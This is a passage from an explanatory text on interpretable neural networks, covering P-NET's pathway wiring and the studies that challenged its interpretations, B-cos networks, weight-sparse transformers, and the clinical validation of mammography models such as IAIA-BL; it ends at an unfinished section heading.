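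P-NET's AUC was 0.93 on tumours held back from training, higher than that of logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines (an older method that separates two classes with a boundary). On two external datasets, it correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic ones. Some of its mistakes may be informative, since patients whose primary tumours it wrongly classed as resistant were more likely to relapse, as judged by blood tests, than those it gave low scores.

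Elmarakeby and colleagues also compared P-NET with a dense network that had the same number of weights. P-NET had the higher average AUC at every sample size, and the difference was statistically significant up to 500 tumours. But the dense network was a weak baseline, because with about 27,700 inputs, a fully connected first layer with 71,000 weights has room for only two or three units. P-NET also did better than a much larger dense network with 14 million weights, which is better evidence that cutting connections helps when there are only a thousand tumours for training.

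Elmarakeby and colleagues used DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method, to find which genes matter most, because the wiring doesn't show this. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for a tumour with its output for a reference input and divides the difference among the units of a layer. They added up each unit's scores over the test tumours and ignored the sign of the total. The published interpretations of P-NET are therefore post-hoc, even though its units have names.

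### MDM4 in the laboratory

The highest-ranked genes included well-known drivers of prostate cancer, such as *AR*, *PTEN* and *TP53*. *MDM4* also ranked highly, which was less expected. Biologists knew that its protein suppresses the tumour-fighting protein that *TP53* encodes, but its role in resistance to treatment was unclear.

Elmarakeby and colleagues followed this up and found that resistant tumours were more likely than primary ones to have many extra copies of *MDM4*. In an earlier screen of 17,255 gene sequences, prostate cancer cells that overproduced *MDM4* resisted enzalutamide, a hormone-blocking drug. When the researchers disabled *MDM4* in four cell lines, viability fell by about 50% to 80% after 12 days. When they treated cell lines with a drug that inhibits the MDM4 protein, those with a normal *TP53* gene were more sensitive than those with a mutated one, as expected if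 MDM4 causes harm by suppressing the protein that *TP53* encodes.

These experiments are good evidence that some prostate cancer cells depend on *MDM4*. They say less about P-NET. The drug also blocks the related protein MDM2, so the last test doesn't isolate *MDM4*. More importantly, a simple count of extra gene copies gives a difference between the two groups of tumours large enough to stand out among 9,000 genes (chi-squared 40.8). A gene-by-gene comparison would probably have flagged *MDM4* too, perhaps along with many others. Since the laboratory work concentrated on one gene, it also can't show how many of P-NET's other unexpected candidates would have passed the same tests. The review *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* was still calling *MDM4* a potential target in 2026. (What would justify calling such a finding a discovery is a separate question.)

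### What the name of a unit guarantees

Interpreting the network by pathway also assumes that a unit named "DNA repair" measures DNA repair. The mask guarantees only that the unit's value comes from genes in that pathway. In the four-gene example, training could shrink the weight of gene 3 to zero, and the DNA repair unit's value would then depend only on gene 4.

Even the sign of the cell cycle unit's output is arbitrary. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of the unit's constant and of every weight into and out of it would leave all predictions unchanged. An output of 0.83 would become −0.83, so neither value alone shows that the pathway is overactive.

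Concept bottlenecks are trained with labels for their concepts, but P-NET is trained without measurements of pathway activity, and each of its layers is trained to predict the type of tumour. A unit may therefore learn to classify tumours using the genes of one pathway, without representing how active that pathway is. Measuring the pathway's activity in the same tumours and comparing it with the unit's output would test this directly. Most of the available evidence is less direct and comes from changing the starting weights, the labels or the wiring.

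### New seeds and shuffled labels

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seeds. The new networks predicted about as well as the published one. Many importance scores were similar, but a substantial number differed. In two of the pathway layers, for example, the top unit in the published network usually ranked second in the retrained ones. DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. Correlations between the importance scores of two training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so one run's scores could be nearly the reverse of another's.

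Averaging over many runs reduces this instability but not the bias caused by the wiring. A pathway with many member genes, or many smaller pathways below it, receives more information and so tends to get a higher score. To isolate this effect, Esser-Skala and Fortelny made artificial data in which every gene was altered in every metastatic tumour and normal in every primary one. All genes were equally informative, yet some units consistently got much higher scores than others. They also shuffled the real labels, which left nothing to learn. The AUC fell to about 0.5, but the importance scores stayed on a similar scale. P-NET already reduces the scores of units with very many direct connections, but this evidently did not remove the bias.

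Esser-Skala and Fortelny propose subtracting the importance scores that a unit gets with shuffled labels from those it gets with real ones. They tested this on separate networks trained for four types of cancer. Correlations between the importance scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. This is strong evidence that much of the pattern in uncorrected scores reflects the catalogue used to wire the network rather than the disease.

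*MDM4* and *AR* kept positive scores in the prostate network, but the score of *TP53* became negative. Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute the original importance of *TP53* to the wiring, because the gene has many functions and so belongs to many pathways. But *TP53* is also an established driver of metastatic prostate cancer, so the correction may lower the scores of genes that are both well connected and important. Such checks were rare. Among the 25 biology-inspired models they reviewed, Esser-Skala and Fortelny found one that its developers had trained repeatedly and one that its developers had compared with shuffled labels.

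### Random pathways

If the real pathways help a network predict, replacing them with random groups of genes should make its predictions worse. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15 published models. They reassigned the connections at random but kept the number of genes in each pathway, so the random versions were exactly as sparse as the originals. They ran each version on 20 random splits of the data. They used the original models' settings, so any bias probably favoured the real pathways.

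The table shows averages for seven of the models. Survival predictions are scored with the C-index, the share of pairs of patients whose order of survival the model predicts correctly. Where there are two figures, Caranzano and colleagues randomised a different part of the wiring for each.

| Model | Task | Measure | Real pathways | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Type of prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
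| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of a cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | Sensitivity to drugs | $R^2$ | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

Random wiring was slightly but significantly better for DeepKEGG, PathDNN and MPVNN. Caranzano and colleagues found no significant difference for the other 12 models, but small differences could still exist. P-NET's AUC varied by about 0.02 between runs, so a real advantage of 0.01 could easily go undetected in 20 runs, though a large advantage is unlikely. For five of the models, 30 different random wirings gave similar results, so the first wiring was not unusually good.

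A likely reason is that a gene still reaches the output through some unit, no matter which genes share that unit. Bottlenecks with meaningless concepts can be accurate for the same reason. Caranzano and colleagues also suggest that the catalogues cover too few genes, and that a fixed list of pathways can't represent changes during disease.

The random versions also recovered known disease genes. Among the 100 most important features in DeepKEGG, 21 had known links to tumours with real pathways and 20 with random ones. This compares only the inputs, which keep their identity when the wiring changes. The pathway units can't be compared in the same way, because a unit that combines random genes has no pathway to represent. The result shows that finding known genes is not evidence that the pathway units represent the pathways they are named after, but it doesn't show that the units are meaningless.

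Lin and Lichtarge's earlier network, BioVNN, did perform better with real pathways than with shuffled ones. It uses Reactome to predict whether a cancer cell line depends on a particular gene for growth. Its AUC was 0.883 with real pathways, 0.845 with shuffled ones and 0.879 for a dense network with 193 times as many parameters. The loss from shuffling, 0.038, is much larger than any loss in the table. BioVNN had over 400,000 combinations of 609 cell lines and 683 target genes to learn from, which may be enough for real pathways to make a difference. But it also uses Reactome to select which genes' activity it receives for each prediction, so some of the benefit may come from choosing good inputs.

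Lin and Lichtarge also found that a pathway's state differed between dependent and non-dependent cells only if the pathway contained the target gene. This partly follows from the mask, because the signal that marks a gene as the target reaches only the pathways that contain it. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the units represent the pathways they are named after.

The group that developed P-NET has since tested it on artificial data with known answers. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) made mutations in a single gene more common in one group of samples. P-NET ranked this gene first whenever it predicted better than chance. On the real tumour data, P-NET scored higher than random forests (at least 0.89 against at most 0.86) on the area under the precision-recall curve,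 a measure that suits rare classes. These results support P-NET's gene rankings and accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show whether real pathways work better than random ones, because random forests are a different kind of model.

Another of their simulations may help explain why random wiring does so well. Some genes differed between the two groups only in how they varied together, the kind of pattern that pathway units are supposed to capture. With 1,000 samples, about as many as the prostate data contain, making this pattern stronger did not help P-NET find those genes. With 10,000 samples, it found 80% of them, but only 60% when other genes had strong effects of their own. If P-NET relies mainly on the effects of single genes, it matters little which genes share a unit.

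### Guaranteeing one property

Prior knowledge can also concern how an output responds to an input, as in the lender's rule that the risk score must never fall as late payments rise. A designer can enforce this rule by allowing only zero or positive weights and nonlinear functions that never decrease on every path from that input to the output. One more late payment then raises each unit on these paths or leaves it unchanged, so the score cannot fall for any applicant, including those unlike anyone in the training data.

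Such a network is called monotonic in late payments. The rest of it can still be opaque, because the size of the increase may depend on every other input. As with an edited curve, a misleading pattern can also survive in correlated inputs. For example, a pneumonia network in which asthma never lowers the predicted risk could still predict a low risk for many asthmatics because they also have chronic lung disease, which it links to lower risk.

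Physics offers stricter rules, such as the conservation of energy. A Hamiltonian neural network takes the position $q$ and momentum $p$ of an object and returns a single number $H$. The predicted motion then follows from the slopes of $H$:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

Along this motion, $H$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

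so it stays constant whatever the weights are, apart from small errors when a computer simulates the motion in steps. For a pendulum without friction, a well-trained $H$ approximates the energy. It depends on only two numbers, so a physicist can plot it. With ten moving bodies, $H$ is an ordinary black box that happens to conserve something. And if the real pendulum has friction, the network is guaranteed to be wrong about its energy.

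Many physics-informed networks instead add a penalty to the training loss for predictions that violate a known equation. This can keep the violations small at the points checked during training, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be small elsewhere.

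## Exact input contributions and sparse wiring in large models

P-NET takes its wiring from a catalogue of pathways, and a Hamiltonian network takes its guarantee from physics. Photographs and text come with no such catalogue. Some designers therefore constrain only the network's arithmetic, so that the output is always a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the input:

$$y = W(x)\,x$$

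An additive network also sums one contribution per input, but there an age of 70 contributes the same amount for every patient. Here a pixel's contribution can depend on the whole photograph, which suits images because pixels of the same grey can belong to a wing or to the water behind it.

### Coefficients that vary with the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed an early design of this kind. One part of the network, $h$, turns the input into a short list of features, or passes the raw inputs on unchanged. Another part, $\theta$, produces a coefficient for each feature:

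$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

This form guarantees very little, because different coefficients can produce the same score. For the loan applicant with a score of 1.9, a debt share of 0.6 and two late payments, a network could write the score as 3.17 × 0.6, with a nonzero coefficient only for debt, or as 0.95 × 2, with a nonzero coefficient only for late payments. Both are correct (up to rounding), but they attribute the score to different inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that without further constraints the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

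Their remedy is to make each coefficient behave like one in a linear model, where it is also the rate at which the output changes. Suppose a network computes $x^2$ and writes it as $\theta(x)\,x$ with $\theta(x) = x$. At $x = 3$ the coefficient is 3, but the output is actually rising at a rate of 6. The training loss includes a penalty on this mismatch:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \left\| \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^T J_h(x) \right\|$$

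Here $\nabla_x f$ is the output's true rate of change, and $J_h$ is the rate at which the features change with the input. In the example, the penalty is 6 − 3 = 3. A network with a low penalty gives similar coefficients to similar inputs.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.1% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On the COMPAS data, the task was to reproduce the risk scores that COMPAS had assigned, not to predict reoffending. Accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression, after Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had removed cases whose label contradicted a large majority of otherwise identical cases.

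They also tested faithfulness by removing features and comparing the drop in predicted probability with the coefficients. In their own network, they removed a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, which lowers the score by exactly the stated contribution, so a good result was very likely. Changing the feature itself would be a harder test, because the other coefficients could change too.

The explanations can still help to trace mistakes. When one network misclassified a photograph of a deer as a ship, its coefficients suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". But the network's features were learned and unnamed, so a reader had to guess what each one meant from the pictures that activated it most.

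### Units that reward a match

B-cos networks build the constraint into every unit instead of relying on a penalty. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, rescale each unit's weights to a length of 1, written $\hat{w}$, and multiply the unit's ordinary response by a power of the cosine of the angle between input and weights:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^T x \times |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

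The cosine is 1 if the input has the same pattern as the weights and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose $B = 2$, the input has length 2 and the cosine is 0.5. A linear unit with these weights would give 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the B-cos unit would give 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A perfectly matching input of the same length would give 2 in either unit, so the partial match produces half the maximum in the linear unit and a quarter in the B-cos unit.

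For any one input, the cosine factor is a fixed number, so the unit in the example acts like a linear unit with its weights halved. A layer of such units acts like a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives $W(x)$. Multiplying each entry in the "woodpecker" row of $W(x)$ by the matching pixel value gives that pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up to the woodpecker score.

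Many ordinary networks also reduce to a linear function for each input, but the resulting weights usually look like noise. Their units add constants, whose combined effect $b(x)$ can't be attributed to any pixel. B-cos networks are designed without these constants. In small versions that kept them, $b(x)$ sometimes accounted for most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes.

The weights of a B-cos network look less like noise because a unit's output can never exceed the length of its input, and reaches that limit only when the input matches the unit's weights perfectly. Training for high scores therefore pushes the weights towards patterns in the images. The row of weights for a class, drawn as a picture, often resembles the object. With only red, green and blue values, a black pixel would contribute nothing whatever its weight, so a crow's black wing would never count.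 Böhle and colleagues therefore give every pixel six values: the amounts of red, green and blue, and one minus each of them.

A larger $B$ produces clearer pictures but somewhat lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 93.8% at $B = 1.25$ to 92.4% at $B = 2.5$. The 2022 version also took up to 60% longer to train and run than an ordinary network of the same size.

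### Accuracy on ImageNet

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, converted many more backbones. The table shows some of their ImageNet results. They trained both versions of the vision transformers in the last three rows themselves. For the other rows, they used published figures for the ordinary network.

| Backbone | Passes through the data | B-cos | Ordinary |
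|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 90 | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 90 | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 600 | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 90 | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| ViT-Large | 90 | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| ViT-Large with four convolutional layers first | 90 | 77.8% | 77.9% |

The accuracy gap was at most about two points for the older convolutional backbones and almost zero for the large transformers, but it was four to five points for ConvNeXt and ten for the smallest transformer. Böhle and colleagues point out that other researchers had carefully tuned the training recipe for ordinary ConvNeXt networks. They expect similar tuning to improve the B-cos versions, which may be right, but they did not test it.

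On nine of eleven convolutional backbones, the B-cos version outperformed an ordinary network trained without the added constants. This suggests that the missing constants explain much of the gap, but the gap remains in practice because anyone who chooses an ordinary network can keep the constants.

Böhle and colleagues tested the contributions by arranging nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the photograph of that class. The B-cos ResNet-50's contributions scored 90%, while evenly spread contributions would score 11%. Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, scored about 58% on the same network and 27% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The grids contained only photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. The test measures only which photograph the contributions fall on, so a map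 that highlighted the water under a duck would score as well as one that highlighted the duck.

### What an exact sum leaves open

A single B-cos unit shows that an input's exact contribution can differ from the change in output when that input is removed. With $B = 2$, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and inputs of 3 and 4, the inputs align perfectly with the weights, so the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 and the first input contributes 1.8. If that input is set to zero, the linear response falls to 3.2 and the cosine to 0.8, so the output is 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56. The output drops by 2.44 rather than 1.8 because removing the first input also reduces the effective weight on the second.

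Exact contributions, unlike additive curves, can therefore fail the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues. The condition is also hard to test on images. A pixel's six values include both the amount of red and one minus that amount, so they can't all be zero in a real pixel, and a network's response to a pixel with all zeros is extrapolation.

The contributions also depend on cosines in every layer, which in turn depend on the rest of the photograph. A map may show that a woodpecker's head added two points to the woodpecker score, but not whether the red colour or the shape was responsible, or whether the tree trunk beside the head raised the weights on it. Ji and colleagues give the same warning about this whole family of networks: explicit contributions can still reflect accidental correlations or interactions between features.

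Böhle and colleagues found that in some of their ImageNet networks, the edges of the image made large positive contributions to every class. For example, the edges might add 12 points to both "husky" and "cat", while the dog in the picture adds nothing to "husky" but takes 15 points from "cat". The scores are then 12 and −3, so the network is right. The contributions to "husky" sum correctly to its score, but the map for "husky" is nearly useless to a reader because it highlights only the edges.

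The difference between the two classes is more informative, since the edges cancel out and all 15 points come from the dog. In the real networks, subtracting the average over all classes also made the object visible again. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training targets to reduce the pressure that drove the scores of wrong classes far below zero, and the contributions then concentrated on the object. But they noticed the problem only because edges are obviously irrelevant. The 2022 paper also reports several units that respond mainly to watermarks, which can help a classifier if they are much more common in some classes than in others.

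In vision transformers, the pixel contributions don't add up exactly to the score, because part of it comes from the learned numbers these networks add to each patch to mark its position. The method still explains attention layers better than raw attention weights do. Attention is a weighted sum with input-dependent weights, so it becomes one more matrix in the product, and the method can trace contributions back to the original patches even after earlier layers have mixed them.

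### Language models with few connections

The same algebra could assign a number to every word in a prompt. These numbers would often be insufficient for a language model, because people want to know what it does with the words, for instance whether it keeps count of open brackets. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, addresses this with a layer of named concepts just before the output, but its backbone remains opaque. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the backbone readable by removing nearly all of its connections.

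Their wiring is sparse, like P-NET's, but training determines the connections. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer weights, usually over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. The program also sets about three quarters of the units' outputs to zero at each point in the network. One part of the model is still a dense table of how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow the previous one. This table is easy to understand, and with it the sparse part doesn't need to learn such pairs.

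These models are small. Most have eight layers and can take in 256 tokens at a time. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained them only on Python code written by other language models.

To find out how a model performs specific tasks, the researchers wrote 20 simple ones with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of units that could still perform it with all other units held at their average values. They call this set and its connections a circuit. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged a model's performance on that task.

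### Two circuits

The circuit for closing a string has nine connections, and a programmer could check it by hand. In the first layer, one unit responds to an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later, an attention component at the end of the string uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

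Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all preceding tokens, so a higher average indicates deeper nesting. A later component compares this average with a threshold.

This account implies that the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because additional tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a single bracket among ten. The complete model, with no units held fixed, did make this mistake. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained unmatched opening brackets. Correct predictions of errors on new inputs are much better evidence that the explanation is faithful than a plausible diagram is.

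Still, these circuits are favourable cases. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. The components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the task uses nine. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task. On harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things.

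The designers constrain the model before training, but a separate search finds the circuits afterwards, so a reader depends on that search as well as on the model. Holding the units outside a circuit at their averages is a fairly lenient test of it. A stricter test gives each supposedly irrelevant unit values that it took on other texts, and early results suggested that this test is much harder for circuits to pass.

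### Cost and checks

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't fit into blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as its other circuits.

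Better software could reduce the computation that sparse models need, but Gao and colleagues expect that these models will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to match the strongest models. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to learn which patterns to look for in larger networks. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits, but the researchers had not managed to keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights.

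OpenAI's researchers made all these measurements themselves, but they released the models and circuits for others to examine. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses one of the released models to test whether single weights have a meaning outside any particular task. This is a harder question, because one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The paper also tests a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights are interpretable on their own in sparse models, but not in dense ones.

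That fraction is the relevant figure, because the paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. In a model where 999 of 1,000 weights are zero, this alone would make 99.9% of the weights "interpretable".

### Reading ordinary models without redesigning them

If people could read ordinary language models directly, they wouldn't need sparse ones. The Pythia-70m result suggests that reading the weights one at a time won't work, but it leaves open whether some change of coordinates would make them readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* presents sparse models partly as a place to develop methods until researchers find such a change.

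Most current work on ordinary models uses a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool to translate a model's internal values into features, then traces how those features affect one another. Gao and colleagues object that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the translation instead of the model. They add that one such method needed thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. However, they are comparing a rival approach with their own, and the rival methods work on much more capable models, so the circuit sizes are not directly comparable.

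Sparse and ordinary (dense) models seem to solve some tasks in similar ways. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, and largely the same tokens were hard for both kinds of model to predict. Gao and colleagues used this similarity in an experiment. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators between the two at every layer, which they call bridges. They then changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark.

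A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. In both experiments the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, so the dense model could do things that the sparse one does not. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers.

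## What clinical studies have shown

Most of the networks described so far were tested on standard collections of photographs, texts and records. A hospital that considers using one needs evidence for three separate claims:

- The network is accurate on that hospital's patients.
- The reasons it gives are right for those patients too.
- Clinicians decide better with the network than without it.

The claims that a network diagnoses accurately, that its reasoning is medically sound, and that it improves doctors' decisions each need separate evidence. A network can reach the right diagnosis through a comparison no radiologist would accept, and doctors can ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Most available studies test only one or two of these claims.

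### A network built on lesion margins

IAIA-BL estimates whether a lesion on a mammogram is malignant. A Duke University team led by Alina Barnett introduced it in 2021. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 review in which IAIA-BL was the only one of 90 models for reading mammograms that was inherently interpretable.

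The network doesn't search for lesions. It receives a part of the mammogram that a radiologist has already marked, with a border of 100 pixels around it. It first compares this image with prototypes, as ProtoPNet does, but its prototypes stand for types of margin, not for diagnoses. A circumscribed margin is sharply defined, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has spikes that radiate into the surrounding tissue. A logistic regression then turns the three margin scores into a probability of cancer. With invented weights, this step might be

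$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1 - 1.5\,s_{\text{circ}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{ind}} + 2\,s_{\text{spic}}$$

If a lesion scores 0.2 for circumscribed, 0.3 for indistinct and 1.0 for spiculated, the log-odds of malignancy are 0.85 and the probability is 70%. If the radiologist thinks the margin is circumscribed and swaps the circumscribed and spiculated scores, the probability falls to 12%. IAIA-BL is therefore also a kind of concept bottleneck, like the network for knee X-rays, with margin types as its concepts.

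A single radiologist labelled the margins in the 516 training images. For only 15 of those images (3%), five for each type of margin, the training data also marked the exact pixels that show the margin. An extra term in the training loss, the fine annotation loss, penalises the network when a prototype responds strongly outside the marked pixels. This is meant to stop the network from using the surrounding tissue.

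### IAIA-BL at Emory and iCAD

The original test set also came from Duke, with 78 images from 49 patients. Moffett and colleagues tested the same trained network on 103 images from 58 patients at Emory University and on 425 images from 207 patients supplied by iCAD, which sells software for reading mammograms. They compared the network with an ordinary ProtoPNet and a black box, VGG-16, both trained on the same Duke images. All three networks had the same kind of backbone. They retrained the black box because the 2021 comparison had contained a programming error.

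| AUC | Network | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type | IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| | Black box | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Malignancy | IAIA-BL | 0.84 | 0.74 | – |
| | ProtoPNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | – |
| | Black box | 0.88 | 0.80 | – |

The iCAD labels record only whether a margin is spiculated, so the margin figures in the last column cover only that distinction. All but two of the 449 iCAD lesions were malignant, which makes an AUC for malignancy almost meaningless. The paper gives IAIA-BL's malignancy AUC at Emory as 0.84 in one place, probably repeating the Duke figure by mistake. The average drop it reports for the three networks, 0.12, is consistent only with an Emory AUC of 0.74.

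All three networks became much worse at classifying margins, so the interpretable design neither caused nor prevented the problem. Such losses are common in medical imaging. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres, in which applying a model to scans from a different manufacturer or protocol lowered the AUC by 0.05 on average.

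Part of the drop in margin AUC may come from the labels, because radiologists often disagree about margins. At Duke, one radiologist labelled both the training and the test images, while several radiologists labelled the images from Emory and iCAD. Biopsies settled which lesions were malignant, so Moffett and colleagues consider the malignancy results more reliable.

The AUC also doesn't measure how the network would perform if a hospital used it with a fixed threshold. For each network, Moffett and colleagues chose a threshold that missed fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke. At Emory, IAIA-BL and the black box each detected 26 of 27 cancers, but IAIA-BL also flagged 65 of the 76 benign lesions, compared with 43 for the black box. IAIA-BL therefore flagged 91 of the 103 images, so its warnings would be of little use to a radiologist. On the iCAD images, IAIA-BL detected 398 of 447 cancers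 and the black box detected 312, but there were only two benign lesions, too few to estimate either network's false alarm rate.

### What activation precision measures

Moffett and colleagues also measured activation precision, the share of a network's high activation that falls inside the radiologist's box around the lesion. In IAIA-BL and ProtoPNet, activation means similarity to a prototype. The black-box network has no prototypes, so they used a post-hoc heat map (GradCAM++) instead.

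| Activation precision | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Black box with GradCAM++ | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

They conclude that interpretability can carry over to new institutions even when performance does not. The comparison with ProtoPNet is good evidence that marking the margins in 15 images, together with IAIA-BL's other changes, keeps the matches on the lesion. But a match on the lesion can still be wrong about the type of margin. At Emory, IAIA-BL had an activation precision of 1.00, yet its AUC for recognising indistinct margins was 0.50, the same as guessing. An explanation such as "this margin looks like that indistinct margin" would have highlighted the lesion correctly but given the radiologist almost no information about its margin, at least as Emory's radiologists judged it.

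The size of the box also affects the score. If the box measures 400 by 400 pixels, the network receives 600 by 600 pixels including the border, and activation spread evenly over the image would score 0.44. With a box of 800 by 800 pixels, the same even activation would score 0.64. Moffett and colleagues note that Emory's boxes seemed looser than the others, and that this may partly explain the rise from 0.94 to 1.00.

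They also argue that the high scores rule out background tissue as the reason for IAIA-BL's poor results elsewhere. The metric can't establish this, because a match inside the box can still depend on tissue outside it, as with ProtoPNet's rectangles. A more direct test would be to replace the tissue outside the box and check whether the margin scores change.

IAIA-BL predicted malignancy at Emory with an AUC of 0.74, even though it uses only margin scores and those scores matched the margin labels poorly. The score for spiculated margins may be enough to explain this, since it has the largest weight and identified those margins with an AUC of 0.73. The scores may also contain information about malignancy beyond the margin type. Researchers could check this by testing whether the scores still separate benign from malignant lesions that have the same margin label.

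### Radiologists rate the comparisons

Researchers can ask radiologists whether a network's comparisons are sound. Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, did this for digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles into a stack of slices. They trained a ProtoPNet to distinguish benign from cancerous lesions. The public dataset they used contains more than 22,000 scans, but only 200, from 101 patients, had the labels and boxes marking the lesions that they needed.

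In Berti and colleagues' study, ProtoPNet had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cancerous and on benign lesions) of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for a black box with the same type of backbone. The AUCs were closer, at 0.66 and 0.64. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the 358 test images were multiple slices from about a fifth of the patients. Berti and colleagues also cropped the test images around the known position of each lesion. In practice, a separate black-box detector would have to find the lesions first, and their best combination of detectors found 76% of them.

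Two radiologists then rated the network's prototypes, comparisons and explanations from 1 to 5. Berti and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as acceptable.

| What they rated | Acceptable to radiologist 1 | Acceptable to radiologist 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance of benign prototypes | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.4 |
| Clinical relevance of cancer prototypes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.9 |
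| Similarity between image and prototype | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 2.85 |
| Trust in the classification, given its explanation | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 2.55 |

The cancer prototypes had the lowest ratings, although they matter most for deciding whether a patient needs treatment. One radiologist said that parts of the explanations did not fit the signs radiologists learn to look for, and suggested that the computer might be reading the image in a different greyscale. If so, the comparisons could be valid, but they would explain little to a radiologist, who couldn't see what they were based on.

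Two raters and 22 cases are too few for firm conclusions. The network also misclassified roughly three images in ten, and low trust is appropriate in those cases, but the average ratings combine correct and incorrect classifications. The ratings are still a useful addition to activation precision, because a prototype can lie entirely within a tumour and show nothing that a radiologist would recognise as a sign of cancer.

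### Breast cancer risk from left-right differences

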